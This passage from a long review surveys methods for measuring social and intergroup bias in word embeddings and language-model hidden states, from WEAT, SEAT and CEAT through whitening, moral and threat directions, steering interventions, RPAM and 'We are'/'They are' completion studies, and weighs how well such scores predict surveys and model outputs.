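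Researchers can also avoid embeddings and count how often a word appears near each group's words, relative to how often those groups appear. When Valentini and colleagues applied such a measure to shuffled text, it showed no clear dependence on frequency, though its scores still leaned slightly toward men. The measure misses related words that rarely occur together. It is also noisy for rare words, so it is least useful for rarely mentioned out-groups, where it is most needed.

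### When frequency is part of the subject

How often people mention a group can be a result of power or prejudice. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found that the frequency of a country's name in BERT's training text correlated at 0.82 with its GDP. Rarely mentioned countries were also harder to tell apart. France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. Controlling for frequency would remove much of this difference from the results, but the model's embeddings of poor countries would still be hard to tell apart.

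Whether to control for word frequency depends on what causes it. If people in a town seldom mention Black names because few Black people live there, the low count is weak evidence of their opinions, and letting it affect the score would be misleading. But if a newspaper ignores a minority because its editors despise them, the low count is a result of prejudice. A regression across many newspapers that controls for frequency would then attribute some of the articles' hostility to frequency, because the papers that mention the minority least also describe it most negatively.

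Downsampling avoids that mistake because deleting random sentences changes how often a newspaper mentions each group without changing what the remaining sentences say. A real difference in how the newspaper describes the groups can therefore survive. The original counts are worth reporting separately, since a newspaper can describe a minority fairly but neglect it by rarely covering it.

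## From word vectors to the hidden states of large language models, 2019 to 2026

A static embedding gives "immigrant" one vector for all its occurrences in a corpus. A large language model computes a new vector each time the word occurs and revises it at every layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so it produces 80 hidden states for each token in a sentence. The bias score is still the in-group words' mean projection minus the out-group words' mean projection, but the researcher now has to choose which sentences, layer and token to take the vectors from, and how to average them.

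### Which token and which layer

Models often split a word into several tokens, and which of them are used can strongly affect a measurement. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared words' positions on a valence dimension in four chat models with people's ratings of the words' pleasantness. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.37 using each word's first token, 0.76 using the average of its tokens and 0.87 using its last token. The last token worked best in all four models.

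These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state reflects only its own token and the ones before it. If a model splits "unethical" into "un" and "ethical", the hidden state for "un" contains no information from "ethical".

The same rule causes a problem for group words. "Immigrants are ruining this town" and "Immigrants are saving this town" differ only after the first word, so a left-to-right model gives "Immigrants" the same hidden states in both. A researcher who used only those vectors could not distinguish a hostile community from a friendly one. BERT avoids the problem because its vector for each word depends on the words both before and after it. With a left-to-right model, the researcher can use the vector of the sentence's last token or average the vectors of all its tokens, but the result also reflects whatever else the sentence is about.

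Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a layer. Kozlowski and Boutyline used layer 8 of their small Llama model and layer 40 of the large one, about 30% and 50% of the way through, because their early tests found clear structure at those depths. They compared the positions of 360 words on 32 scales with the ratings of 1,750 Americans, and the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. A check like this on ordinary words is a good way to choose the layer before measuring the group words. Trying all 80 layers of the large model on the group words and reporting the largest gap makes it too easy to find bias.

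### Sentence templates and sampled sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into simple sentences that should add almost no meaning. The researcher then turns each sentence into one vector and applies WEAT's formula to these vectors. *IndiBias* (2024), a benchmark of social biases in India, uses template sentences such as "Anjali is here" and takes the hidden state of a marker at the start of each sentence as its vector.

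SEAT found many significant associations, but its results varied in puzzling ways between models and tests. Its developers suggested that the templates might not be neutral, since some words fit a given template more naturally than others. They also suspected that cosine similarity was a poor measure for these vectors. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) extended the tests to the word's own contextual vector, which should depend less on the rest of the template. It included 92 tests, most of them on gender and race.

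The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan proposed in 2021, uses sentences that people actually wrote. As *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) explains, the program collects random occurrences of each word on Reddit, picks one of the resulting vectors for each word, and computes WEAT's effect size. By default it does this 10,000 times. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) describes the outcome as an approximate distribution of effect sizes, which a random-effects model then combines into one number. In the standard form of that model,

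combined effect = sum of wᵢ × dᵢ / sum of wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in draw i, vᵢ is the uncertainty of that draw, and τ² is how much the true effect varies from one set of sentences to another.

The spread is often more informative than the combined effect. If the effect sizes average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model favours the same group in nearly every draw of sentences. If the standard deviation is 0.8 and the values follow a bell curve, it favours the other group in about 35% of draws. The p-value is much less useful, because the researcher chooses the number of draws and every draw reuses the same word lists. With 10,000 draws and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is only 0.008, so even an average effect of 0.02 would count as significant.

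For intergroup bias, CEAT's main advantage is that the sentences can come from the communities being studied. A researcher could pass sentences written by conservatives and sentences written by liberals through the same model and compare the two distributions of scores. When the sentences are chosen at random from Reddit, the score mixes the model's associations with those of whoever wrote the sentences.

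### Sentences that bring out each pole

Pole words also have to be placed in sentences. "Lawmakers asked whether the policy was moral" would make equal sense with "immoral", so a vector from that sentence does little to separate the poles. "She returned the wallet because she is a moral person" works better because it would not make sense with "immoral".

Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) automated this choice in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*. They started with 723 pairs of opposite poles, each a set of related adjectives from WordNet, and collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective. They hid the adjective in each sentence and used BERT to estimate how likely its synonyms and antonyms were to fill the gap. They discarded sentences where the antonyms were more likely on average, kept the 100 where the synonyms were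 most likely, and averaged the adjectives' vectors from those. They also standardized each dimension of the vectors by subtracting its mean across about 370,000 words and dividing by its standard deviation.

They ran the leave-one-out test on each dimension and called it consistent if the left-out adjectives fell nearer their own pole on average at both ends:

| Method | Average score of left-out words | Consistent dimensions |
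|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardized | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, chosen sentences, standardized | 0.133 | 512 |

Standardizing alone raised BERT's average score above GloVe's, but BERT gave more consistent dimensions than GloVe only when the researchers also chose the sentences. Three students who ranked the five methods' descriptions of occupations also preferred BERT with both steps, giving it an average rank of 1.97, compared with 3.49 for GloVe.

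Lucy and colleagues then replaced every job title in a set of Wikipedia sentences with "person", to see whether the surrounding text alone would reveal the occupation. The resulting vectors mostly reflected the word "person" rather than its context, and the highest-scoring poles were similar for all occupations. Useful differences appeared only after they compared each occupation's scores with those of "person" in general. Similarly, a community's vector for "liberals" probably comes mostly from BERT's training and only a little from what the community wrote, though the double difference removes much of what two communities' vectors share.

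They applied the method to fourteen years of posts from online men's communities hostile to feminism, and found that references to women moved toward the "detestable" pole. The poles came from Wikipedia and stayed fixed, so changes in how the communities used adjectives couldn't change the scale. But the scores still measure association. In the occupation data, for example, words for health workers lay close to "unhealthy", presumably because health workers treat sick people.

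### Measuring a group word by its effect on "person"

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used this influence of context as their measurement. They wrote phrases that list words for twelve characteristics, such as age, religion and social class, and end with "person". They changed one group word at a time and projected the vector for "person" onto the valence dimension from their linear classifier. Because "person" comes last, even a left-to-right model has already processed every group word. The method also scores the same word in every phrase, so the group words' own vectors, with their differences in frequency and spelling, don't enter the score directly.

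Across five models, the average effect size was 0.60 for "cisgender" over "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" over "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" over "homosexual". In GPT-Neo, more than 90% of the most pleasant tenth of phrases contained "heterosexual", and more than 99% of the most unpleasant tenth contained "homosexual". These shares exaggerate the difference between typical phrases because they come from the extremes. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations between their averages would produce the 90% share, and a gap of 2.0 would produce the 99% share. Those gaps are still large, but the phrases are unlike ordinary writing, in which people seldom call anyone a "cisgender person" except when discussing gender identity.

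Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of phrase to study the effect of telling a chat model to check its own understanding for bias. The variance in the valence of "person" across phrases fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, and by 55% to 82% when the prompt left out the explicit guidance. Some of the drop may simply be due to the longer conversation, which may make "person" depend less on the group words in every respect. Measuring the variance along a few unrelated dimensions would show whether the change is specific to valence.

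### Names on a morality dimension

In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) come closest to a moral bias score for large language models. They built seven dimensions in each of twelve models. One runs from low to high morality and is defined by 69 words such as "evil" and 51 such as "humane". They used another model to write up to five example sentences for each word. They then averaged each word's vectors over its tokens, its sentences and all layers, and subtracted the low pole's average from the high pole's.

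Instead of projecting words onto each dimension separately, they solved for all seven coordinates at once. With just two dimensions of length one, morality and sociability, the calculation is simple. If c is the cosine between them and a word's ordinary projections are m and s, its joint morality coordinate is

(m − c × s) / (1 − c²)

This resembles subtracting valence from a moral dimension. The sociability coordinate accounts for how friendly a name sounds, so friendliness alone doesn't make the name score as moral.

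As a test, the researchers predicted whether further words from the same dictionary belonged to the high or low end. Accuracy for morality ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, the best overall of the seven dimensions. But the extra words for morality include 635 low and 205 high, so always answering "low" would give an accuracy of about 0.76. The Llama models clearly beat that, at 0.87 or 0.88, but GPT-2 only matched it, at least with zero as the dividing line. GPT-2 and the Gemma models did better on some dimensions when they divided words at the average score instead.

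They then compared 100 names common among American women with 100 common among men, in sentences such as "This is Mary". In most models, the women's names scored higher on warmth, which combines morality and sociability, and the men's names higher on competence. All twelve models showed some significant difference. These differences are stereotypes stored in the models, and neither sex is the models' in-group. The seven dimensions don't include threat.

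### Crowded vectors and whitening

In many contextual models, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, as if crowded into a narrow cone. Suppose every vector consists of a shared part of length s and an individual part of length one at right angles to it. Two unrelated words then have a cosine similarity of

s² / (s² + 1)

Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.997 in GPT-2, which would make s² about 332. Two quite similar words, whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.5, would then score 0.9985, which is 0.0015 higher than two unrelated words.

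A component shared by all the vectors does little harm to a bias score by itself, because it cancels when the researcher subtracts one pole from the other, or one group from the other, provided the vectors have similar lengths. The greater danger is a few directions along which the vectors vary enormously, often for reasons unrelated to the research question.

An invented model has two directions. One reflects word frequency, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other reflects morality, with a standard deviation of 1. The in-group average minus the out-group average is (2, −0.5), so the in-group is slightly less moral. The moral pole minus the immoral pole is (2, 1), because the moral words are also more common. The dot product is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which makes the in-group look more moral. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (0.2, −0.5) and (0.2, 1), whose dot product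 is 0.04 − 0.5 = −0.46, which correctly shows the in-group as less moral.

Whitening makes this correction in every direction at once:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. Ono and colleagues estimated both from up to 100,000 samples per model. They averaged each test word's contextual vectors over up to 20 sentences, whitened the averages and reran WEAT.

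Whitening helped most where the vectors were most crowded together. In GPT-2, the correlation between cosine similarity and people's judgements of word similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on one standard test and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. In word2vec, whose vectors are barely crowded, both correlations changed by less than 0.03. Before whitening, GPT-2 also ranked weapons as more pleasant than musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87 for instruments. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05, so instruments ranked as more pleasant, in agreement with what people say.

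Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In total, 29 of the 70 changed materially, including those whose effect size shifted by more than 0.5. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were about race. In GloVe, the bias toward European American names on the longest list fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

Whitening can remove genuine associations, so its effect on those racial associations does not show that they were never real. The contrast between good and bad is among the strongest patterns in these models, and whitening shrinks it along with any distortions. Word frequency could also explain part of the result, since the African American names are rarer, but Ono and colleagues leave the cause open. The amount of crowding does not reliably predict which results will change. One of ten test results changed for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT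 with an average cosine of 0.954, while three changed for word2vec, whose average cosine was 0.059. Reporting scores both before and after whitening seems wiser than relying on either alone.

### Comparing models through shared reference sentences

Fine-tuning, or further training, can produce two versions of the same language model, for example one trained on left-wing forums and another on right-wing ones. Fine-tuning changes the space of hidden states, so the same sentence can have different vectors in the two versions without any change in meaning.

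Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to a fixed list of 1,000 reference sentences. Each model computes these similarities with its own vectors, but the first number always refers to the first reference sentence, so the lists are comparable across models. The researchers then measure how far a sentence about a group lies from positive sentences ("This person is trustworthy") and negative ones ("This person is unreliable"):

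B = mean distance to negative sentences − mean distance to positive sentences

ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the original model

In an invented example, a positive reference sentence has similarities (0.8, 0.2), a negative one has (0.4, 0.6), and fine-tuning changes neither. The group's sentence moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.6), so its distance to the negative sentence falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its distance to the positive one rises from 0.1 to 0.5. B therefore falls from 0.4 to −0.4, and ΔB is −0.8.

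To test the measure, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmful and harmless data, then blended the resulting models in different proportions. ΔB followed changes in the bias of the models' outputs in 15 of 18 settings, with correlations as strong as −0.84. It scored 0.96 at identifying the more biased Llama models on one benchmark, compared with 0.78 for SEAT, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure of how far the vectors had moved, regardless of direction, scored 0.86, so much of the signal is that the model has changed. When they trained 21 Llama models separately, ΔB jumped between 0% and 10% harmful data but didn't distinguish between larger amounts. They conclude that ΔB can show that fine-tuning has increased bias, but not which groups are affected.

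For two opposing communities, the original model drops out of the comparison:

ΔB in the left's model − ΔB in the right's model = B in the left's model − B in the right's model

It is useful because it shows which copy moved. Comparing the two copies only with each other wouldn't reveal whether the left's model had shifted against conservatives while the right's had hardly shifted against liberals. The sentences would need changing for that purpose, because "trustworthy" and "unreliable" mix morality with competence and general approval.

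### Moral directions

Recent studies of morality in large models mostly build their directions from whole sentences. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the five moral foundations, such as care, they averaged the last token's hidden states over about 200 short scenarios. They then subtracted the average over scenarios about other foundations or about social conventions.

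They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation separated the posts better than chance, but often only slightly. The standardized distances between the two sets of scores, each taken from the layer with the greatest separation, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Base models already showed the pattern, so it comes from ordinary training on text. Instruction tuning changed it differently in each family, strengthening care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakening all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

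They found that in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers, meaning that the labelled posts scored below the baseline. In the instruction-tuned version, this happened in 4% of layers. A researcher who picked a layer of the base model without checking could report a bias with the wrong sign.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared such directions in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, by training six linear classifiers, each to separate sentences about one foundation from matched neutral sentences. (The sixth foundation, liberty, is a later addition to the theory.) Each classifier was trained on only 32 pairs, but resampling the pairs gave similar directions in the later layers. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 between the directions for six other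 concepts, such as tense and topic.

So the foundations partly overlap. If six directions of length one all have a cosine of 0.26 with each other, their average has a cosine of √((1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6) = 0.62 with each of them. A single moral dimension would therefore capture much of each foundation but also miss much of it. These figures depend on the method, since using differences of averages instead of classifiers raised the mean cosine from 0.22 to 0.41 in a separate comparison. The shared part may also be emotion, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't test for that.

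Yu and colleagues contrast one moral concern with others, and Reblitz-Richardson contrasts moral content with neutral content, so neither study's directions run from moral to immoral. Nurses, their patients and people who abuse patients could all score high on a care direction. Like the relevance ratings in the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, these directions need a second measure to distinguish virtue from vice.

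### Threat and hostility

The best evidence on threat comes from *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, which simulated a town of agents using Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The researchers examined the model's hidden states as well as what the agents said. They wrote short scenes in which an out-group threatened people's safety and resources (realistic threat) or their values and traditions (symbolic threat), and matching scenes in which it didn't. For each kind of threat, they averaged the last token's hidden state over 120 threatening scenes and subtracted the average over 120 harmless ones.

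On 300 new scenes of each type, threatening scenes scored higher than their harmless counterparts by 2.90 standard deviations for realistic threat and 1.25 for symbolic threat. A third direction, built from the contrast between the two threats, separated realistic from symbolic scenes by 3.95 standard deviations. The model therefore distinguishes the two kinds of threat, as intergroup threat theory does. The sizes of these gaps are harder to interpret because the scenes were paraphrases with the same structure, which keeps the spread within each type small and makes the standardized gaps large.

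The researchers built a hostility direction differently, using the model's own responses. They told the model to react to members of the other group in a hostile or a peaceful way, then subtracted the average for peaceful responses from the average for hostile ones. They then projected onto this direction the beliefs they had given the simulated agents, such as a strong feeling that the other group threatens one's traditions. Symbolic threats scored 6.38 standard deviations higher on hostility than statements denying any threat, and realistic threats scored 3.89 higher.

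But the order was reversed in the agents' behaviour, where realistic threat raised the rate of hostile actions about twice as much as symbolic threat did (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). A larger projection on "hostility" didn't mean more hostile acts, even within one model and one set of experiments.

### What an intervention adds

A projection shows that a hidden state contains a pattern. It can't show that the model uses the pattern when it writes. To test that, researchers add the direction to the hidden state while the model is running:

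h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction and α sets the strength. If the output changes as predicted, the direction affects behaviour.

The threat study tried this on 20 new encounters with the other group, generating ten responses to each. Another model rated the responses' hostility from 1 to 5. The average was 1.63 without intervention, 4.44 with the hostility direction added and 1.40 with it subtracted. Directions built from the threat beliefs raised hostility much less, by 0.55 standard deviations for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat, compared with 5.22 for the hostility direction. That large effect is partly expected because the hostility direction was derived from hostile responses. The smaller effects are more interesting because nothing in the prompt mentioned a threat. However, the belief statements also differed in wording ("strongly feel" against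 "do not feel"), so these directions may reflect some emphasis and negation as well as threat.

Yu and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a foundation's direction moved the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The same intervention also shifted answers about political ideology. Such side effects are predictable. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word along one dimension, the model's judgements of it on other dimensions changed in proportion to their cosine with the first. Pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" would also make the model more likely to call it soft. Pushing "immigrants" toward "immoral" would probably make the model describe them as more dangerous, even if it had no separate association between immigrants and danger.

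An intervention also says little about bias if it is far stronger than the difference it is supposed to explain. Kozlowski and Boutyline added a vector one-third as long as the word's own. For a word at right angles to the dimension, that raises the cosine from 0 to 0.31, nearly 16 times a gap of 0.02 between two groups. A fairer test would move the out-group word only as far as the in-group word's position:

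h′ = h + (p_in − p_out) v

Here v has length one, and p_in and p_out are the two words' dot products with it. If the model then describes the out-group more favourably, the measured gap affects what the model writes. Moving the word equally far in random directions would show how much change to expect from any shift of that size.

### Group words on both dimensions

None of these studies places words for an in-group and an out-group on both a moral and a threat dimension:

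| Study | Words or text projected | Moral scale | Threat scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Names and gender terms | Low to high morality | None |
| Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues | "Person" after group words | None, only valence | None |
| Jeliński and colleagues | Sentences about groups | None, only positive and negative | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit posts | Five moral concerns | None |
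| *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* | Scenes and statements of belief | None | Realistic and symbolic |

The study by Schuster and colleagues would be the easiest to extend, since it already has names, a morality dimension and a procedure that works in twelve models. A researcher would need to add words for danger and safety, sentences that bring out each, and group words for communities that are actually opposed. Because the procedure solves for all coordinates together, adding a threat dimension would also change every name's morality score. A name that had scored low on morality only because the model associates it with danger would get a higher morality score.

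## Whether the scores predict people's views and models' outputs, 2017 to 2026

Adding threat and group words to an existing procedure would produce a bias score, but researchers would still need to check that score against something other than the vectors. They have compared bias scores with people's beliefs and with models' writing. The two comparisons can give different results, because a model's vectors might reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text while later training keeps those prejudices out of its answers.

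### Agreement with surveys

In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues showed that WEAT and the IAT found bias in favour of the same groups. Surveys allow a stricter comparison because respondents can rate each group numerically on each scale. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared publicly available embeddings with survey answers across 17 dimensions of social meaning and found close agreement on average. Agreement was much closer for gender than for race, a difference that Kozlowski and colleagues' survey also showed. Joseph and Morgan were highly confident in the agreement only for the most salient beliefs.

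One likely reason is that English constantly marks gender, through pronouns, first names and words such as "actress", while writers often leave race unstated. If so, embeddings should capture a view that a community often repeats, such as partisans' belief that the other side is corrupt, better than a mild suspicion that people rarely express.

Surveys are the wrong test for some questions, however. Researchers often use embeddings to show that news coverage of a minority departs from the facts, and Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* that outside data can't validate such a score. Similarly, if a newspaper is more hostile than its readers, a score that matched the readers' survey answers would be wrong about the newspaper's attitudes. A match can also have a cause unrelated to attitudes, as with the regional WEAT scores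 that mostly tracked how often tweets mentioned Black names.

### What readers notice

Müller and colleagues tested whether people who read a text notice the associations that the score measures. They started from an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles, which had measured how close ethnic and religious groups lay to words for admiration and words for fear:

score = (mean cosine with admiration words − mean cosine with fear words) / standard deviation of all these cosines

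The researchers chose Italians, whom the articles portrayed in a balanced way, and assembled three packages of sentence pairs. In the admiration package, one sentence in a pair might mention an Italian actor and the other an actor's "admirable" performance. The fear package used words such as "escalation" in the same way, and a control package avoided both kinds of words. The articles contained too few suitable fear sentences about Italians, so they took sentences about Spanish people and changed the nationality.

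The researchers then deleted all other mentions of Italians from the articles, inserted one package of sentences at a time, and trained 100 GloVe models on each version. The median score was positive for the admiration package, negative for the fear package, and between the two for the control package. Finally, 1,937 volunteers each read 50 sentences from one package and rated how they portrayed Italians.

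The ratings mostly followed the scores. The choice of package explained 20% of the variation in how positive the portrayal seemed, 21% in perceived admiration and 16% in perceived fear. But readers of the admiration package saw no less fear than readers of the control package. A single scale from fear to admiration can't represent this result, because moving toward admiration on it always means moving away from fear.

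The experiment is good evidence that readers notice large differences in scores, but weaker evidence that they notice the indirect link through words like "actor", because they also read the sentences with explicit emotion words. Fifty sentences full of fears and escalations may have made everything in them seem grimmer. A stricter test would give everyone the same emotional sentences and change only the sentences about Italians.

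The researchers also chose linking words from the extremes of the fear–admiration dimension, so the result may not hold for small differences like those between two communities' models. The volunteers judged what the sentences expressed, not what they believed about Italians.

### From a score to a model's output

An early study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2021), compared embeddings' bias scores with the bias of applications built on them, across hundreds of trained models. It found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. A developer who lowered an embedding's WEAT score therefore couldn't assume that an application built on it would treat people more equally.

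Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, argue that a better measure can predict behaviour. Their Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) uses the scores a language model assigns to possible next words. The researcher puts a target word t into a short prompt that begins "These words are associated", and records the model's score z for each attribute word v as the next word. RPAM turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

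p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / sum of exp(z(w, t)) over all attribute words w

The target's valence is the mean share of the 25 pleasant WEAT words minus the mean share of the 25 unpleasant ones. If the pleasant words together get 60% and the unpleasant words 40%, the valence is (0.60 − 0.40) / 25 = 0.008.

In GPT-2, RPAM's valence scores, which use shares, correlated at 0.79 with people's pleasantness ratings. With the same prompt but without converting to shares, the correlation was −0.37. Shares and raw differences can rank target words in opposite orders. Suppose that after one target word, the pleasant words have a total probability of 0.002 and the unpleasant words 0.001. After another, the totals are 0.020 and 0.015. The raw difference is larger for the second target, but the pleasant words' share is smaller, at 57% instead of 67%.

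RPAM is more closely related to projection than it looks. In these models, z is the dot product of the last hidden state h and an output vector o for the candidate word. For two candidate words a and b, the denominator cancels:

ln(p(a, t) / p(b, t)) = h · (o_a − o_b)

The right-hand side is the dot product of a hidden state with the difference between two words' vectors, like an unscaled projection onto a dimension with one word at each pole. RPAM uses the hidden state and vectors that directly determine the next word, whereas a projection in a middle layer may have little effect on the model's output.

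Hodel and colleagues tested RPAM on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and the chat version of Mistral-7B. In every model, RPAM reproduced the expected direction of bias in all ten WEAT tests. Because every one of those tests has an expected bias, a measure that always found stereotypes would also score perfectly. The researchers had also tuned the prompts on GPT-2 using the same human data, which may have raised GPT-2's results.

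The comparison with the models' own outputs is more informative. The chat model rated words for pleasantness. The other two models, one of them a version of GPT-2 further trained on film reviews, classified phrases from reviews as positive or negative. The table compares how well RPAM and human ratings predicted these outputs. The first row gives rank correlations, and the other two give F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which random guessing would score 0.5 here.

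| Model and task | RPAM | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat version, 398 words | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, 804 review phrases | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 trained on reviews, 856 phrases | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For both Mistral models, people's ratings predicted the output better than the model's own probabilities did. RPAM's scores for the chat model also correlated at about 0.7 with the human ratings, which means that much of the 0.73 correlation between RPAM and the model's answers reflects the ordinary meanings of words. Controlling for the human ratings reduces that correlation to roughly 0.3, so RPAM seems to detect something specific to the model, but less than the 0.73 implies.

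The words in this test range from very pleasant to very unpleasant, while group words usually differ much less. If the group words' RPAM scores varied only a third as much and the errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.34. Hodel and colleagues haven't tested whether RPAM predicts how a model treats social groups.

RPAM's success doesn't contradict the 2021 finding, because Hodel and colleagues compared *words within a model* and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared *models with one another*. Suppose the gap in how a model treats two groups equals its bias score multiplied by a number k that differs between models:

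| Model | Bias score | k | Gap in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

Within each model, the score perfectly predicts which groups fare better. But model C has the highest score and treats the groups most equally. Kozlowski and Boutyline's nudging experiment suggests that k varies widely between models. k is probably more stable among versions of a single model, which could explain why Jeliński and colleagues' measure followed the outputs of blended models fairly well.

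### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Researchers can also look for intergroup bias directly in what models write. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models write at least 2,000 sentences each, half beginning with "We are" and half with "They are". A separate model classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

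Of the 56 models that received only those opening words, 52 were significantly more likely to write a positive sentence after "We are" than after "They are", and 50 were significantly more likely to write a negative one after "They are". In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 45% of the "We are" sentences were positive. In text that people had written on the web, the odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively.

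Some of the gap may be unrelated to group loyalty. For example, one GPT-2 model generated "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds more like text from a recruitment page than intergroup bias.

A second experiment reduces this problem by comparing the same models before and after further training. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats:

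| Increase in odds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentence after "We are" | 86% | 361% |
| Negative sentence after "They are" | 83% | 550% |

Dividing the odds ratios after training by those before removes the gap that the models already had. This gives about 2.5 (4.61 / 1.86) and, for hostility, 3.6 (6.50 / 1.83), so training on partisan tweets had a large effect, especially on hostility.

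Both kinds of sentences became less positive after training, but the drop was smaller for "We are" sentences. The "We are" figure therefore doesn't mean that the models praised their own side more, though a researcher without the original models for comparison could easily have thought so.

To find which tweets were responsible, Hu and colleagues retrained the smallest GPT-2 model without the positive sentences about "us" and the negative sentences about "them". Both biases fell to about their original level or below. This is strong evidence that such sentences produce the effect, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to partisans. Training another copy on tweets about sport or cooking would help separate the effect of partisanship from that of Twitter's general tone.

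The pattern also appears in two collections of ordinary conversations between people and chatbots. The odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher when the models wrote "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 57% higher when they wrote "They are". For sentences the users wrote, the odds were 86% and 158% higher. The models may have picked up some of their tone from the users, so the models' figures don't isolate their own tendencies.

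### Assigned political identities

Instead of retraining a model, researchers can simply tell it which side it is on. In December 2025 Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to complete the same phrases as a conservative or a liberal. GPT-4.1 rated the sentences from 0 to 100 for favouritism toward the in-group or hostility toward the out-group. The hostility scores for four of the models were:

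| Model | As a conservative | As a liberal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 76.8 | 69.7 |
| Grok-3.0 | 82.3 | 73.4 |

GPT-4.1's hostility score was 45.2 without a political identity and considerably higher with either a liberal or a conservative one. Liberal identities generally produced similar or greater in-group favouritism than conservative ones. Asking for sentences about the opposing party by name raised hostility by a further 9.1% on average for liberal identities and 7.7% for conservative ones.

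The difference between conservative and liberal identities is less certain than the effect of having any identity. GPT-4.1 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and its ratings differed from people's by 12.6 points on average. Averaging many sentences removes random errors, but not a tendency to rate one side's phrasing as more hostile. Such a tendency could easily explain Llama's gap of 3.3 points. Hu and colleagues' retrained models did differ in the same direction, with Republican tweets increasing both biases more than Democratic ones. But a model told to act as a conservative reproduces an image of conservatives that may be a caricature.

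The model's existing leanings also affect the result. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), GPT-4o's average agreement without an assigned identity was 2.43 for liberal value statements and −1.53 for conservative ones. A Democratic identity raised its agreement with liberal statements by 0.41 points, and a Republican identity raised its agreement with conservative ones by 2.43. GPT-4o was therefore far more biased as a Republican when judged by the change, even though it agreed less with its own side's statements as a Republican (about 0.90) than as a Democrat (2.84). The Democratic identity made less difference because the model already agreed with liberal statements.

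Scoring sentence completions for sentiment measures the tone of what a model writes, which projection can't do. But "They are liars" and "They are dangerous" both count as negative, so the score doesn't separate morality from threat. It also doesn't show who "they" are, and most completions name no group, though one GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets wrote about "the evil Democrats". Projection uses named groups and separate scales for morality and threat, and it can detect associations that never appear in the model's output.

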